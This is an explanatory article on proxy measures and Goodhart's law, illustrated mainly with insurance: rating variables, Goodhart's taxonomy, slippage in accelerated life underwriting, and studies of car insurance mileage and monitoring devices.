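# Proxy measures in classification and Goodhart's law

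## Targets, proxies and the rules built on them

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record because the quantity they care about is too hard or too expensive to measure. A car insurer, for example, would like to know how well each customer drives. *Insurance Rating Variables* (2019), from the Casualty Actuarial Society and Insurance Information Institute, explains that judging one person's driving is difficult and subjective, and that doing so for many thousands of policies would be far too expensive. Insurers therefore ask for the driver's age and years of driving experience, which are easy to establish and track driving skill closely enough to help set a price. Devices that record how a car moves have begun to replace these proxies.

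Health plans, mortgage lenders, aid programmes and AI developers all rely on proxies. The best-known account of how proxies fail is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The law does not cover every failure, because some proxies were poor from the start and others become unreliable without anyone trying to exploit them.

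The *target* is the quantity that a decision is about. For an insurer, it is a policyholder's expected claims, which is the average number of claims such a person would make multiplied by the average cost of a claim. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the target. A *classification rule* uses a case's measured features to assign it to a class, such as accept, refuse or a particular price band. In insurance, *underwriting* is deciding whether to accept an applicant, and in which class. A *rating variable* is a feature that helps set the price, and a *risk class* is a group of people who pay the same rate because their expected claims are similar.

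Many rules now rely on a statistical model, which is trained to predict a recorded outcome called the *label*. The label is easily mistaken for the target. An insurer's target is each driver's expected loss, and its label might be the claims it paid last year, but in a single year a careful driver can have more claims than a reckless one. Walters (1981), in *Risk Classification Standards*, calls an individual's expected loss unknowable, "even by the insured himself". Observing one driver for longer improves the estimate only slowly, because accidents are rare and the driver changes in the meantime. Insurers therefore pool the recent records of many similar people and charge each of them according to the group's average. A proxy can be one of the features that sort people into groups, or it can be the label that measures what each group costs.

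### Risk factors and rating factors

*Rating Factor Selection and Generalised Linear Modelling*, a chapter of the textbook *Pricing in General Insurance*, distinguishes risk factors from rating factors. A *risk factor* is anything that makes a policyholder more or less expensive to cover, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *rating factor*, or rating variable, is something the insurer uses to set the price. The two coincide only where the insurer can measure the real cause. A car insurer would like to know whether an applicant is aggressive, incompetent or inclined to fall asleep at the wheel, but asking would not get useful answers, so the questionnaire covers age, profession and type of vehicle. For a house, the risk factor is its position in relation to water, and the rating factors are its altitude and its distance from the river.

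The tests that actuaries apply to a rating variable push them towards proxies. According to the textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), the variable must first separate groups whose costs really differ, and each group must be large or stable enough for a reliable estimate. The variable must also be objective, inexpensive to administer and verifiable. A surgeon's skill surely affects the cost of malpractice insurance, but nobody can score it objectively, so insurers use board certification, years of experience and past malpractice claims. Some building features help a house withstand high winds, but only a trained inspector can identify them, and the inspection can cost more than the improvement in pricing is worth. Annual mileage predicts car accidents, but some insurers have left it out of their prices because owners estimate it badly and insurers can't check it cheaply.

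The measures that pass these tests tend to be ones a clerk can read off a document. These can include direct causes of higher or lower losses, such as a sump pump, which reduces water damage by draining the basement and is easy for an insurer to confirm. But skill, care and temper tend to fail. Walters, whose seven standards include resistance to manipulation and reasonable cost, points out that a search is not worthwhile if it costs ten dollars per policy to find the few customers who could save twenty.

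Regulators and actuaries have long disagreed about whether a rating variable should also *cause* the losses it predicts. In 1978 the Massachusetts insurance regulator argued for variables that policyholders can control and that have a causal link to losses, and objected to the idea of charging redheads more than brunettes even if the statistics supported it. Walters rejected the causal requirement and asked only for a reasonable relationship to the hazard. Living in a river valley does not make the river flood, and a past accident does not cause the next one, but both are related to the hazard. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a draft revision of the US professional standard that was open for comment until May 2024, would similarly require actuaries to have a rational explanation for the link between characteristic and risk, but not proof of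 cause. Work on the revision continued through 2025, according to the Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Walters has the stronger argument about pure prediction. Causality matters little until people start to change the variable, and then it matters a great deal. The accident record is a better example of this than the river valley. A driver who pays for a dented bumper without reporting it keeps a clean record but drives no better than before, whereas a family that moves out of the valley really does cut its flood losses.

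An insurer that distrusts its proxies can lose money by charging everyone the same price, because its competitors may not do the same. Werner and Modlin describe a market of 100,000 people, split equally between two companies. Half the people have expected costs of $230 a year and half have expected costs of $130. One company charges everybody the average, $180. The other finds a variable that separates the groups and charges each its own expected cost. If one customer in ten shops around each year, the first company gains high-cost customers, loses low-cost ones and ends the first year $250,000 short. It has to raise its price to $185, which drives away more low-cost customers, and by the fifth year it is charging $197.20 and still losing money. Actuaries call this adverse selection. Real variables don't sort people perfectly, as the one in this example does, but even a mediocre proxy gives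 the company that uses it some of the same advantage.

### A thousand applicants

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much a mediocre proxy achieves and how it decays. Suppose 1,000 people apply for insurance and 100 of them are high-risk. The insurer cannot tell which ones are high-risk, but it can see a sign that high-risk people usually show, and it refuses anyone who shows it. The sign appears in 80 of the 100 high-risk applicants and in 90 of the other 900.

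The rule therefore refuses 170 people, of whom 80, or 47%, are high-risk. More than half of those it turns away are people the insurer would have been glad to have. This happens even though the sign is wrong about only one low-risk applicant in ten, because there are nine times as many low-risk applicants to be wrong about. In general, if a share p of applicants is high-risk, and the sign appears in a share s of them and a share f of the rest, then the high-risk share among those refused is

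sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

which here is 0.08 / 0.17. Among the 830 people the rule accepts, only 20 are high-risk, or 2.4%, against 10% of all applicants. The insurer has a good bargain, at some cost to the 90.

If half of the 80 learn what the insurer is looking for and hide it, they are still as risky as before, but the rule now refuses 130 people, of whom 40, or 31%, are high-risk. It accepts 870, of whom 60, or 6.9%, are high-risk. The effect on the average cost of an accepted applicant depends on how much more a high-risk applicant costs than a low-risk one. With Werner and Modlin's costs of $230 and $130, the average rises by about 3%. If a high-risk applicant cost ten times as much as a low-risk one, it would rise by a third.

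The same 40 people might instead have lost the sign by actually becoming low-risk. The last row of the table shows that case.

| | Refused | High-risk among refused | Accepted | High-risk among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone responds | 170 | 80 (47%) | 830 | 20 (2.4%) |
| 40 people hide the sign | 130 | 40 (31%) | 870 | 60 (6.9%) |
| 40 people become low-risk | 130 | 40 (31%) | 870 | 20 (2.3%) |

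Hiding the sign is *gaming*, which means changing the proxy without changing the target. Becoming low-risk is *improvement*, which changes the target and, as a result, the proxy. The insurer cannot tell gaming from improvement on the day of the decision, since 130 people show the sign in either case. It can see the difference only months or years later, in the claims of the people it accepted. The people it refused never file a claim with it, so it cannot directly observe the fall from 47% to 31%.

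Werner and Modlin draw the same distinction in a footnote, to clear up an apparent contradiction in their own criteria. They want a rating variable that policyholders cannot manipulate by supplying false information to get a cheaper rate, but they also think it preferable for policyholders to have some control over their class, for example by buying a car with safety devices to earn a discount. Walters doubted that prices improve behavior much. Few drivers at the time wore seat belts, despite the evidence that belts save lives, and Walters did not expect a surcharge of a few dollars to have more effect than that evidence. Walters thought a surcharge might instead change whether drivers reported their accidents.

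### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. Central banks in the early 1970s could not control inflation directly, so many tried to control the quantity of money, which past data had linked to nominal incomes and hence to inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure for which this relationship had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the one for the chosen measure had broken down worst. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation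 and no deeper analysis.

Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience of running the new one "troublesome and at times unhappy". *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England study, compared the Bank's forecasts with actual outcomes from 1971 to early 1974. The forecasts for narrow money were far off in only a few quarters. Broad money, which the Bank called M3, grew persistently faster than the Bank's equations predicted, and the study attributes this to changes in how banks behaved after the reform. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that relationships like those in the equations break down because financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets".

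Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. The critique holds that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another, because people adjust to the change. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, whose critique still allows forecasters to make predictions by building people's likely reactions into the model.

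The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was school testing. When scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as a sign of what pupils know and also distort the teaching. Goodhart's sentence concerns only the statistical relationship, not the harm to the process being measured.

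The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote today comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had worded the idea similarly a year earlier. "Target" here means an aim that somebody has set. This is nearly the reverse of its meaning in the other definitions in this section, where the target is the underlying quantity and the measure is its proxy.

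Strathern's wording is also the most sweeping. Goodhart's regularities only *tend* to collapse, and Campbell's indicators become more corrupted the more people use them, but Strathern's measure stops being good. Taken literally, that is false of the driver's age. Insurers have used it to set prices for decades, and it still predicts accidents, because drivers cannot change their age and insurers can check whether they are lying about it. Whether a proxy stays accurate once it is used depends a good deal on what people can do to it and how difficult or expensive that is, and Strathern's wording mentions neither.

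### Four ways for a proxy to break

Manheim and Garrabrant try to be more exact in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a regulator who has a goal but can observe only a proxy, and who admits every case where the proxy reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure on the proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four types, which often occur together. Garrabrant had introduced these types in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball.

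The *regressional* type arises because a proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Height helps in basketball, but in Garrabrant's example the best player is 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. In the *extremal* type, selection reaches cases unlike any in which people had observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between these two types to the difference between interpolating within the data and extrapolating beyond it.

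In the *causal* type, the regulator changes something, expecting the goal to follow, but it does not. Steele gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. In the *adversarial* type, other people with their own aims learn which proxy is in use and exploit it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. Gaming by insurance applicants is also of this type.

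In his post, Garrabrant names the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. According to the later paper, however, its categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell first discussed, since neither law was ever formally stated. The monetary episode seems to involve more than one type. Banks did change their behaviour, but a country that picks the measure of money with the steadiest record is also partly picking luck, so some of the steadiness would have disappeared the next year even if every bank had carried on as before. Goodhart also allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 could account for some of the breakdown, though not for why the chosen measures fared worst.

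A proxy can fail even when nobody reacts to it. The regressional and extremal types require only that someone select on the proxy, and the rule for the 1,000 applicants refused 90 low-risk people and accepted 20 high-risk ones before anyone had hidden anything. A proxy may also measure something other than the target from the start. A surgeon with several malpractice claims may be unskilled, or may take the difficult cases that other surgeons decline. The link between proxy and target can also weaken over time. When Steele introduces the example of the rings, he concedes that marriage and parenthood no longer go together as closely as they once did, and this happened without any government interfering in the sale of rings.

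## Life insurance without blood tests

Many American life insurers have moved from direct measurements towards proxies, unlike car insurers, who are gradually replacing crude proxies with better measurements. Applicants for large life insurance policies used to see an examiner, who measured their height, weight and blood pressure and sent blood and urine samples to a laboratory. Since about 2010, insurers have excused a growing share of applicants from the examination and laboratory tests, and have relied on databases and the applicants' own answers instead.

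The insurer's target is the applicant's expected claims, which depend on how likely the applicant is to die while the policy is in force. A blood test was a good proxy for that and hard to fake. The answers and records that replaced it are mostly proxies for what the test would have found. Many insurers still check a random sample of the people they excuse from the test, so they can estimate what they lose by replacing it.

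### Who skips the tests

Insurers call the practice *accelerated underwriting*. They waive the laboratory tests and medical examination for applicants who look like good risks, and still require them of everyone else. The applicant first fills in a form, usually electronic, about height, weight, tobacco use and medical history. The insurer then checks whether the type of policy, the applicant's age and the amount of cover fall within the program's limits. Klein and Li's *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (2023), which covered 24 insurers for the Society of Actuaries, gives the most common limits as ages 18 to 60 and amounts from $100,000 to $1 million. The amounts have kept rising, and *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a 2024 survey by Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), gives an average maximum of $2.5 million.

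If the applicant is eligible, the insurer looks up records. All 27 companies in Munich Re's survey routinely used prescription histories, driving records and MIB, a database through which insurers share information from earlier applications. Most also checked identity and criminal history, and over half used credit data. Many consulted medical claims or electronic health records, but often only for some applicants. A set of rules or a statistical model then sorts the cases, usually with some review by a human underwriter. Applicants whose records suggest low risk get an offer without tests, and the others go on to the tests. In Klein and Li's survey, 59% of applications were eligible in 2022, and the insurers expected to waive the tests for 46% of those, or about a quarter of all applications.

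The main attraction of accelerated underwriting is speed. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 insurers, it took a median of 7 days to reach a decision, against 22 for traditional underwriting. Approved applicants also ended up with a policy more often (78% against 63%), though part of that gap may be because healthier people get more attractive offers.

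According to *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting* (Morant, 2019), the programs of around 2010 covered at most $100,000 and cost noticeably more than policies with tests, to make up for the information insurers gave up. Few programs met their sales targets, and their customers often died sooner than expected, because healthy people could pay less by taking the tests. By 2019 most programs offered the same classes and premiums as full underwriting. This made them attractive to healthy people, but customers no longer paid extra to cover the insurer's mistakes.

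### Holdouts, audits and slippage

An insurer can find out how many mistakes it is making by taking an *audit sample*, which means picking cases at random and making the better, more expensive measurement. Life insurers do this in two ways. In a *random holdout*, the insurer asks an applicant who qualified to skip the tests to take them anyway before it makes a final offer. In a *post-issue audit*, the insurer sells the policy first and then obtains a statement from the customer's doctor or an electronic health record. In both cases, an underwriter decides which risk class the fuller evidence supports and compares it with the class the program chose. If an audit uncovers a serious misstatement, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy.

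*Mortality slippage* is the extra mortality that these errors imply relative to full underwriting. In Morant's example, an accelerated program has put 49 people in its preferred class, whose premium assumes 80% of the mortality in a standard table. Full underwriting would have put only 40 of them there.

| Class under full underwriting | People | Assumed mortality | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
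| Preferred | 40 | 80% | none |
| Standard | 6 | 125% | 28% |
| Smoker | 1 | 200% | 12% |
| Substandard | 1 | 250% | 17% |
| Decline | 1 | 500% | 43% |

To get the slippage, the insurer adds up the mortality of the classes in which people belong and divides it by the mortality of the classes they were sold:

slippage = (sum over the correct classes / sum over the classes sold) − 1.

The 49 people should average 100%, and the insurer has charged them for 80%, so slippage in this class is 25%. The one person the insurer would have refused under full underwriting accounts for more of the slippage than the six who belonged in the standard class. Without that person, the average would be just under 92%.

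### What the checks have found

*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024), a study for Munich Re, pooled such checks on over 33,000 people who applied to 30 programs from 2013 to 2023. Sixteen programs supplied holdouts and 18 supplied post-issue audits, including four that supplied both. The check led to the same class as the program in 81% of cases. Estimated slippage was 12% in the holdouts and 15% in the audits. The checks confirmed more than 1,400 tobacco users, 40% of whom had not disclosed their tobacco use. The figure for all applicants who smoke could be lower, because a program that sends admitted smokers for tests keeps them out of its samples.

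A similar study, Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus*, uses more than 37,000 checks from over 25 companies, some of which may also be in Munich Re's data. It also estimates slippage at about 15%, but individual programs ranged from around 5% to over 30%. About 1.8% of accelerated policies went to people whom full underwriting would have declined or postponed, and these policies accounted for 6 of the 15 percentage points of slippage. Another 2.1% went to tobacco users at non-tobacco prices, which added 3 points. Programs that waived the tests for more than half of eligible applicants had twice the slippage of those that waived them for under 40%.

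Agreement with the program's class was 81% overall, 86% in post-issue audits and 77% in holdouts. The audits still showed more mortality slippage than the holdouts, although their higher agreement would lead one to expect less. Seeman and Herzog examine this discrepancy in a follow-up, Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*.

Some errors cost an insurer far more than others. Suppose an insurer has sold 100 policies at the preferred rate, which in Swiss Re's illustration assumes 90% of average mortality. If a check finds that 20 of these people belonged one class lower, at 105%, the insurer classified 80% of them correctly, and the implied slippage (expected mortality above the level assumed) is 3.3%. If a check finds only four errors, but all four are people the insurer should have refused, at an assumed 500%, the insurer classified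 96% correctly, but the implied slippage is 18%. Accuracy is a poor proxy for the cost of errors because it counts an overlooked cholesterol reading and an overlooked drug habit as one error each.

Holdouts and audits find different errors because they use different evidence. The fresh laboratory tests in a holdout are good at detecting high cholesterol and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Many of the resulting corrections move a person by one or two classes. The doctor's file used in an audit seldom includes a cotinine test, but it may record a diagnosis or a history of substance abuse that the applicant left out, and those often lead to a refusal. Holdouts are also nine times as likely as audits to show that the program was too harsh. These findings count as negative slippage and lower the total, perhaps by too much. Swiss Re points out that healthy people who get a poor offer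 tend to buy from a competitor, so the insurer never collects the extra premium. Swiss Re's own estimate therefore gives these cases less weight.

Klein and Li's survey found the reverse, with slippage averaging 17% in holdouts and 9% in audits. But only six insurers supplied an audit figure, and the 15 holdout figures ranged from −4% to 70%. Small samples could produce much of that spread. The smallest sample in Munich Re's study had 74 cases. In a sample that size, one missed decline, at five times average mortality, adds more than five percentage points to the measured slippage. Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, written for Canadian insurers, recommends several hundred to a thousand holdouts a year.

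Most of these numbers come from companies with something to sell. Reinsurers offer consulting and software, and because they pay a share of the claims, they also have a reason to want insurers to be careful. Swiss Re's paper recommends the company's own tool for reading medical records. Klein and Li work for Milliman, a consulting firm with its own risk scores for life insurance applicants. Still, insurers' own estimates are not very different. In Gen Re's survey, 66% of the companies that gave an estimate put their slippage between 6% and 15%.

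### Honesty and the chance of a test

Before launching a program, an insurer often runs old applications through the new rules to estimate how many it would have misclassified. Morant explains why this estimate is too low. The old applicants knew that a blood test was coming, so they had little to gain by lying. People answer more truthfully when a test may follow, which actuaries call the *sentinel effect*. Without the test, applicants become somewhat less honest, and no study of old applications can show by how much.

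In *Decline Mortality*, a paper for the reinsurer PartnerRe, Nagel (2024) reports that live checks have often found worse misclassification than retrospective studies had predicted. Insurers had worried mainly about smokers hiding their smoking, but applicants also understated their weight and left out substance use, diabetes, high cholesterol and high blood pressure. These omissions often mattered more than insurers had expected. They are clear cases of gaming, because a false answer does not lower the applicant's risk of death.

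It is harder to tell whether applicants are getting better at gaming the programs. Munich Re and Swiss Re both find that slippage has risen over the years. Swiss Re gives two reasons. Insurers have been waiving the tests for a larger share of applicants, and customers and sales agents increasingly know they may avoid them. Only the second is gaming. Undisclosed tobacco use has also risen in Munich Re's pooled data, and the follow-up article connects this with growing awareness of the programs. But when Seeman and Herzog followed individual programs over consecutive years, about as many showed a fall as a rise. A changing mix of programs therefore probably explains much of the increase in the pooled data. Insurers have mostly measured such reactions afterwards, rather than predicting them as formal models of people responding to a rule are meant to do.

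Random holdouts help to restore the sentinel effect, because any applicant might still have to give blood. This complicates using them to measure lying, since an insurer that finds little lying in its holdouts and abolishes them may then get more.

Withdrawals are a more serious problem. An applicant who has hidden something can respond to a request for a blood sample by dropping the application and trying another company. Munich Re's 2022 survey found that 10% of holdouts withdrew on average, and Swiss Re has seen rates from 10% to well over 30%. If an insurer should refuse 20 of 1,000 holdouts, but 100 withdraw, including ten of those 20, it tests 900 people and finds only ten of the 20. The rate of missed declines then appears to be 1.1% instead of 2%, and their contribution to slippage appears to be 4.4 percentage points instead of 8.

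Many people withdraw for innocent reasons, such as annoyance at being promised a quick decision and then sent for tests. Klein and Li found that 15% of fully underwritten applicants withdraw too, so a rate of 10% does not prove that anyone is hiding anything. Pickett and Holt (2019), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, suggest recording withdrawals alongside the test results and comparing them with the rate before the program began. Post-issue audits avoid the problem, since the customer already has the policy and does not have to do anything. But they depend on the customer having seen a doctor, and young men in particular often haven't.

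### From the audit to the death rate

Even a perfect sample of post-issue audits would not measure mortality directly. The audits show which class full underwriting would have assigned, and that class is itself a proxy for mortality. A table of assumed mortalities links each class to a death rate, and the most important entry in the table is also the least certain.

That entry is the 500% mortality figure for people whom full underwriting would have declined. Nagel describes it as conventional wisdom. Insurers turned these people away, so they have no record of when these applicants died. At 500%, a 2% rate of missed declines adds 8% to expected mortality. If the true figure is 900%, it adds 16%, enough to wipe out the profit on many policies.

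Nagel tried to do better with data from Milliman on nearly 27 million applicants, some 838,000 of whom had died. The data did not record which applicants insurers had refused, so Nagel identified probable refusals with a risk score based on prescriptions, diagnoses and credit. The score was another proxy, but this time the data included actual deaths. The 500% figure looked reasonable over a long horizon but did not fit shorter ones well, because the excess deaths came disproportionately in the early years. A single multiplier can therefore mislead an insurer that sells ten-year policies. The figure also differed between men and women, and the cause of the refusal matters as well. PartnerRe's later *Surprise Findings* (2026) studied applicants with disqualifying test results and measurements. It found that mortality for people with a body mass index of 50 or more was about 500% and changed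 relatively little over time.

Full underwriting is also an imperfect standard for measuring slippage. It relies on medical evidence, while many accelerated programs also use credit or lifestyle data. Swiss Re argues that if these data really do predict death, the people who pass such a screen are healthier than their blood tests alone would suggest, and the usual calculation overstates slippage. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, a paper from the reinsurer RGA, find that the standard formula also leaves out people whom an insurer refuses because of the new records but would have accepted under the old tests. If these people really are dangerous risks, the estimate of slippage should be lower to reflect the benefit of refusing them.

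Hu and Pickett also separate the extra deaths and the lost premium that a slippage figure combines. Accepting an applicant who should have been declined adds a person to the insured pool, and so raises the number of deaths the insurer pays for. Putting an insurable person in too good a class doesn't change the number of deaths, but the insurer collects too little premium. By this reasoning, about 6 of Swiss Re's 15 points are extra deaths and the rest are lost premium.

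Actual claims could settle much of this, but there are still too few. Most programs began in 2017 or 2018 and selected young, healthy people. If slippage is really 12%, an insurer needs about 280 expected deaths to distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence, since random variation in a count of 280 is around 6%. Among applicants aged 31 to 35 in Nagel's data, about 0.11% died per year, so 280 deaths would take some 250,000 policy-years. The pandemic distorted several of the years since the programs began, and Swiss Re reports that some insurers cannot identify their accelerated policies in their claims systems. In a Gen Re (2024) survey, 38% of companies were monitoring early claims. PartnerRe wrote in April 2026 that credible direct measurements were still "many years away".

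The Society of Actuaries' *Upcoming Studies* lists a study of individual life insurance mortality from 2018 to 2024 for release in 2026. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2018-24 Individual Life Mortality Experience Study Data Request* (2025) asks insurers to mark policies issued without collecting blood or urine. This would allow a large-scale comparison of death rates, but the comparison would not be simple because insurers chose the healthier-looking applicants to skip the tests. The untested group could have fewer deaths than the tested group and still have more than its premiums assumed.

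### When waiving the tests pays

An insurer can accept some slippage if the tests cost more than they save. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, another RGA paper, recommend a measure in dollars for programs whose purpose is to cut costs. Their example is a 35-year-old man who does not use tobacco and wants $250,000 of cover for 20 years. The program puts him in the super preferred class, and full underwriting would have put him in standard. They suppose that this error adds $69 to the present value of his expected death benefit, meaning the expected claim discounted to today's money. The insurer averages such costs over all its accelerated policies, and waiving the tests pays if

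saving per policy > average added expected claims per policy.

The paper gives no price for the tests, so suppose they cost $100 and that, among 100 men like the one in the example, the program makes the same error with 20 and also accepts two it should have refused. In Swiss Re's illustrative scale, super preferred means 75% of average mortality and standard means 120%, so the $69 error is a difference of 45 percentage points. At that rate, accepting a man as super preferred when he should have been refused, a difference of 425 points, costs about $650. The 20 smaller errors cost $1,380 in total and the two larger ones $1,300, or about $27 per policy, so the insurer is about $73 per policy better off without the tests.

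If the same men want $1 million each, the claims are four times as large but the tests still cost $100. The errors then cost $107 per policy, so testing everyone would be cheaper. The $69 is illustrative, and doubling it would double all of these error costs. The example suggests why insurers that have raised their limits above $2 million often demand more records for the largest policies. Seeman and Herzog found that percentage slippage was lower for larger policies, and named those stricter requirements as a possible reason.

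For a program meant to raise sales, Hu and Kocisak prefer to measure slippage as a percentage of expected mortality. They compare slippage to the cost of a sales promotion, since the insurer accepts a smaller margin on each policy in the hope of selling more. Large policies also bring in more premium, so a percentage is the more natural measure. Let m be the profit margin before slippage and s the slippage, both as a percentage of expected claims. If we ignore any savings on tests, the insurer gains if it sells more than m / (m − s) times as many policies as before. With slippage of 12% and a margin of 30%, sales must rise to more than 1.67 times their previous level. With a margin of 20%, they must rise to more than 2.5 times that level, and with a margin of 12% or less, no increase is enough. The calculation also assumes that the new customers are as healthy as the old ones, which is doubtful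 if some of them applied because there was no blood test.

The choice of measure should depend on the program's results as well as the insurer's goals. If most of the program's customers would have bought a policy anyway, there are too few extra sales to pay for the slippage, and the dollar measure applies. In Gen Re's survey, the most common goal was a faster decision, which 52% of companies named among their top three, compared with 41% for higher sales and 24% for lower costs. A faster decision may bring in new customers, or it may only please those who would have bought anyway.

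Electronic health records might make the choice less stark, because an insurer can now get them almost immediately and without a blood test. Munich Re had underwriters assess over 800 past applications with and without the records. Using the records raised the share of cases that could get an accelerated decision from 68% to 79%. It also helped underwriters identify some applicants who would have received an offer but should have been refused. Munich Re concludes that the records are worth far more than they cost, and suggests that they could bring mortality back to the level of full underwriting. However, they would weaken the post-issue audit, because an insurer that has already read a customer's health record learns little by reading it again after the sale. If the record omits the customer's smoking, the insurer will need a cotinine test to detect it.

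## Car insurance, from the driver's age to measured driving

Car insurers have never had an equivalent of the blood test. The American companies that sold the first car policies in the late 1890s set premiums mainly by the vehicle's horsepower (Hartwig and Gordon, 2021, *Behavioral Validation of Auto Insurance Rating Variables*). Insurers have since found proxies that are closer to the target. Age and address describe drivers' circumstances, mileage describes how much they drive, and a device in the car can record how they drive.

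### Age, address and mileage

Teenage drivers are nearly three times as likely as others to be in a fatal crash, according to Hartwig and Gordon, who write for an insurers' trade association. Getting older doesn't in itself make someone a better driver, but older drivers tend to have more experience and better judgement. Age therefore misclassifies people who don't fit this pattern, such as a 40-year-old who passed the driving test last month. Drivers also can't change their age except by waiting.

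An address is nearly as easy to establish as an age. In the association's data, claims cost about 20% more than average in the most densely populated areas and about 20% less in the least dense. Location itself causes part of this difference. Someone who moved from a village to a city and drove the same way would meet more traffic, and might also face more theft, more expensive repairs and more lawsuits. Few people move house to lower their premium, but a city driver can give a relative's rural address, which lowers the premium without changing the risk.

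Of the three, mileage has the clearest causal link to accidents, since every trip is another chance to have one. It is also the easiest to change, because a driver can either drive less or report a smaller number. Leaving mileage out of the price is unfair to people who drive little. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, cite a Brookings estimate that 63.5% of insured households would save an average of $496 a year if they paid entirely by the mile. They also cite forecasts that drivers on such a plan would cut their mileage by about 10%. But even an accurate mileage figure doesn't show whether someone drove on an empty motorway at noon or a wet city street at midnight.

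### What a class average says about one driver

In the 1970s, American actuaries and regulators argued over how much the average for a class says about any one member. SRI International, a research organisation, measured this with a ratio:

efficiency = variance between the classes' average expected claims / variance of all drivers' expected claims.

The efficiency would be 100% if everyone in a class had the same expected claims. Woll, in *A Study of Risk Assessment*, illustrates the measure with ten equal groups of drivers, with expected accident frequencies from 0.01 to 0.10. If an insurer assigns alternate groups to two classes, the class averages are 0.05 and 0.06 and the efficiency is 3%. If it instead puts the five safest groups in one class and the rest in the other, the averages are 0.03 and 0.08 and the efficiency is 76%. Even then, the worst drivers in the safer class are expected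 to have five times as many accidents as the best drivers in that class.

SRI put the efficiency of actual car insurance classes at about 30%. In 1977 the Massachusetts State Rating Bureau used this figure to argue that insurers could not avoid mixing very different drivers in the same class, and that the state should stop them from pricing groups by expected cost.

Woll objected to the way SRI had estimated the bottom half of the ratio from actual claims. If each driver's risk is steady, luck alone gives the number of claims a variance equal to its mean (this is the Poisson distribution), and any variance beyond that must come from differences between drivers:

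variance of expected claims = variance of actual claims − mean number of claims.

But a driver's risk changes over time. A hard winter or a temporary job across town exposes someone to more danger for a while, and SRI's method counts this as a lasting difference between drivers, so its estimate of efficiency is too low. In the ten-group example, the true variance of expected claims is 0.000825. If chance differences in drivers' exposure added the same amount again, SRI's method would estimate the efficiency of the best split at 38% instead of 76%. Following drivers for longer would help to separate lasting differences from chance, because the variance due to lasting differences grows with the square of time, while the variance due to chance grows only in proportion to time.

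Woll's objection is sound, but it doesn't help a careful driver in an expensive class. Walters answered that nobody can offer such drivers a fairer price without knowing who they are, and that it might take 20 or 30 years of accident records to identify one. Walters also wrote that if insurers could identify the safer drivers in a class and still charged them the class price, those drivers would be subsidising the rest. A recording device might let insurers identify them.

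### Safer drivers, or drivers being safer

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an early American monitoring program, using data on more than a million customers of one insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into the car for up to six months. They knew that high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking would count against them, but not how the insurer used these to set prices. Drivers who joined got an average discount of 4.6%. Those who finished got a further discount at renewal, which averaged about 7% and continued in later periods. The insurer spent about $35 per monitored driver, including postage, data transmission and overheads.

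Drivers who completed the program made fewer claims than other customers. Safer drivers might have been more likely to volunteer, or the device might have made the volunteers drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman could separate these explanations because monitoring covered only the first period, and they could follow the same people after it ended. Their estimates, before adjustment for differences between customers, imply the following numbers of liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months.

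| | First six months | Each six months of the following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in the first six months | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Not monitored | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The gap between the groups was 13 claims per 1,000 during monitoring and 5 afterwards. The remaining 5 reflect the safer people who had volunteered, and the other 8 are the effect of monitoring. Adjusted for the features that the insurer used in pricing, the effect is 9 claims per 1,000, which is 23% of the claims the same drivers made afterwards. The devices recorded only 142 days on average, and scaling the effect up to a full six months gives 29.5%.

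This is the source of the paper's headline figure, that drivers became 30% safer. The figure compares monitored driving with later driving, not earlier driving, because Jin and Vasserman had no claims data from before people joined the insurer. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), describes the result more exactly as 30% fewer claims than in later periods.

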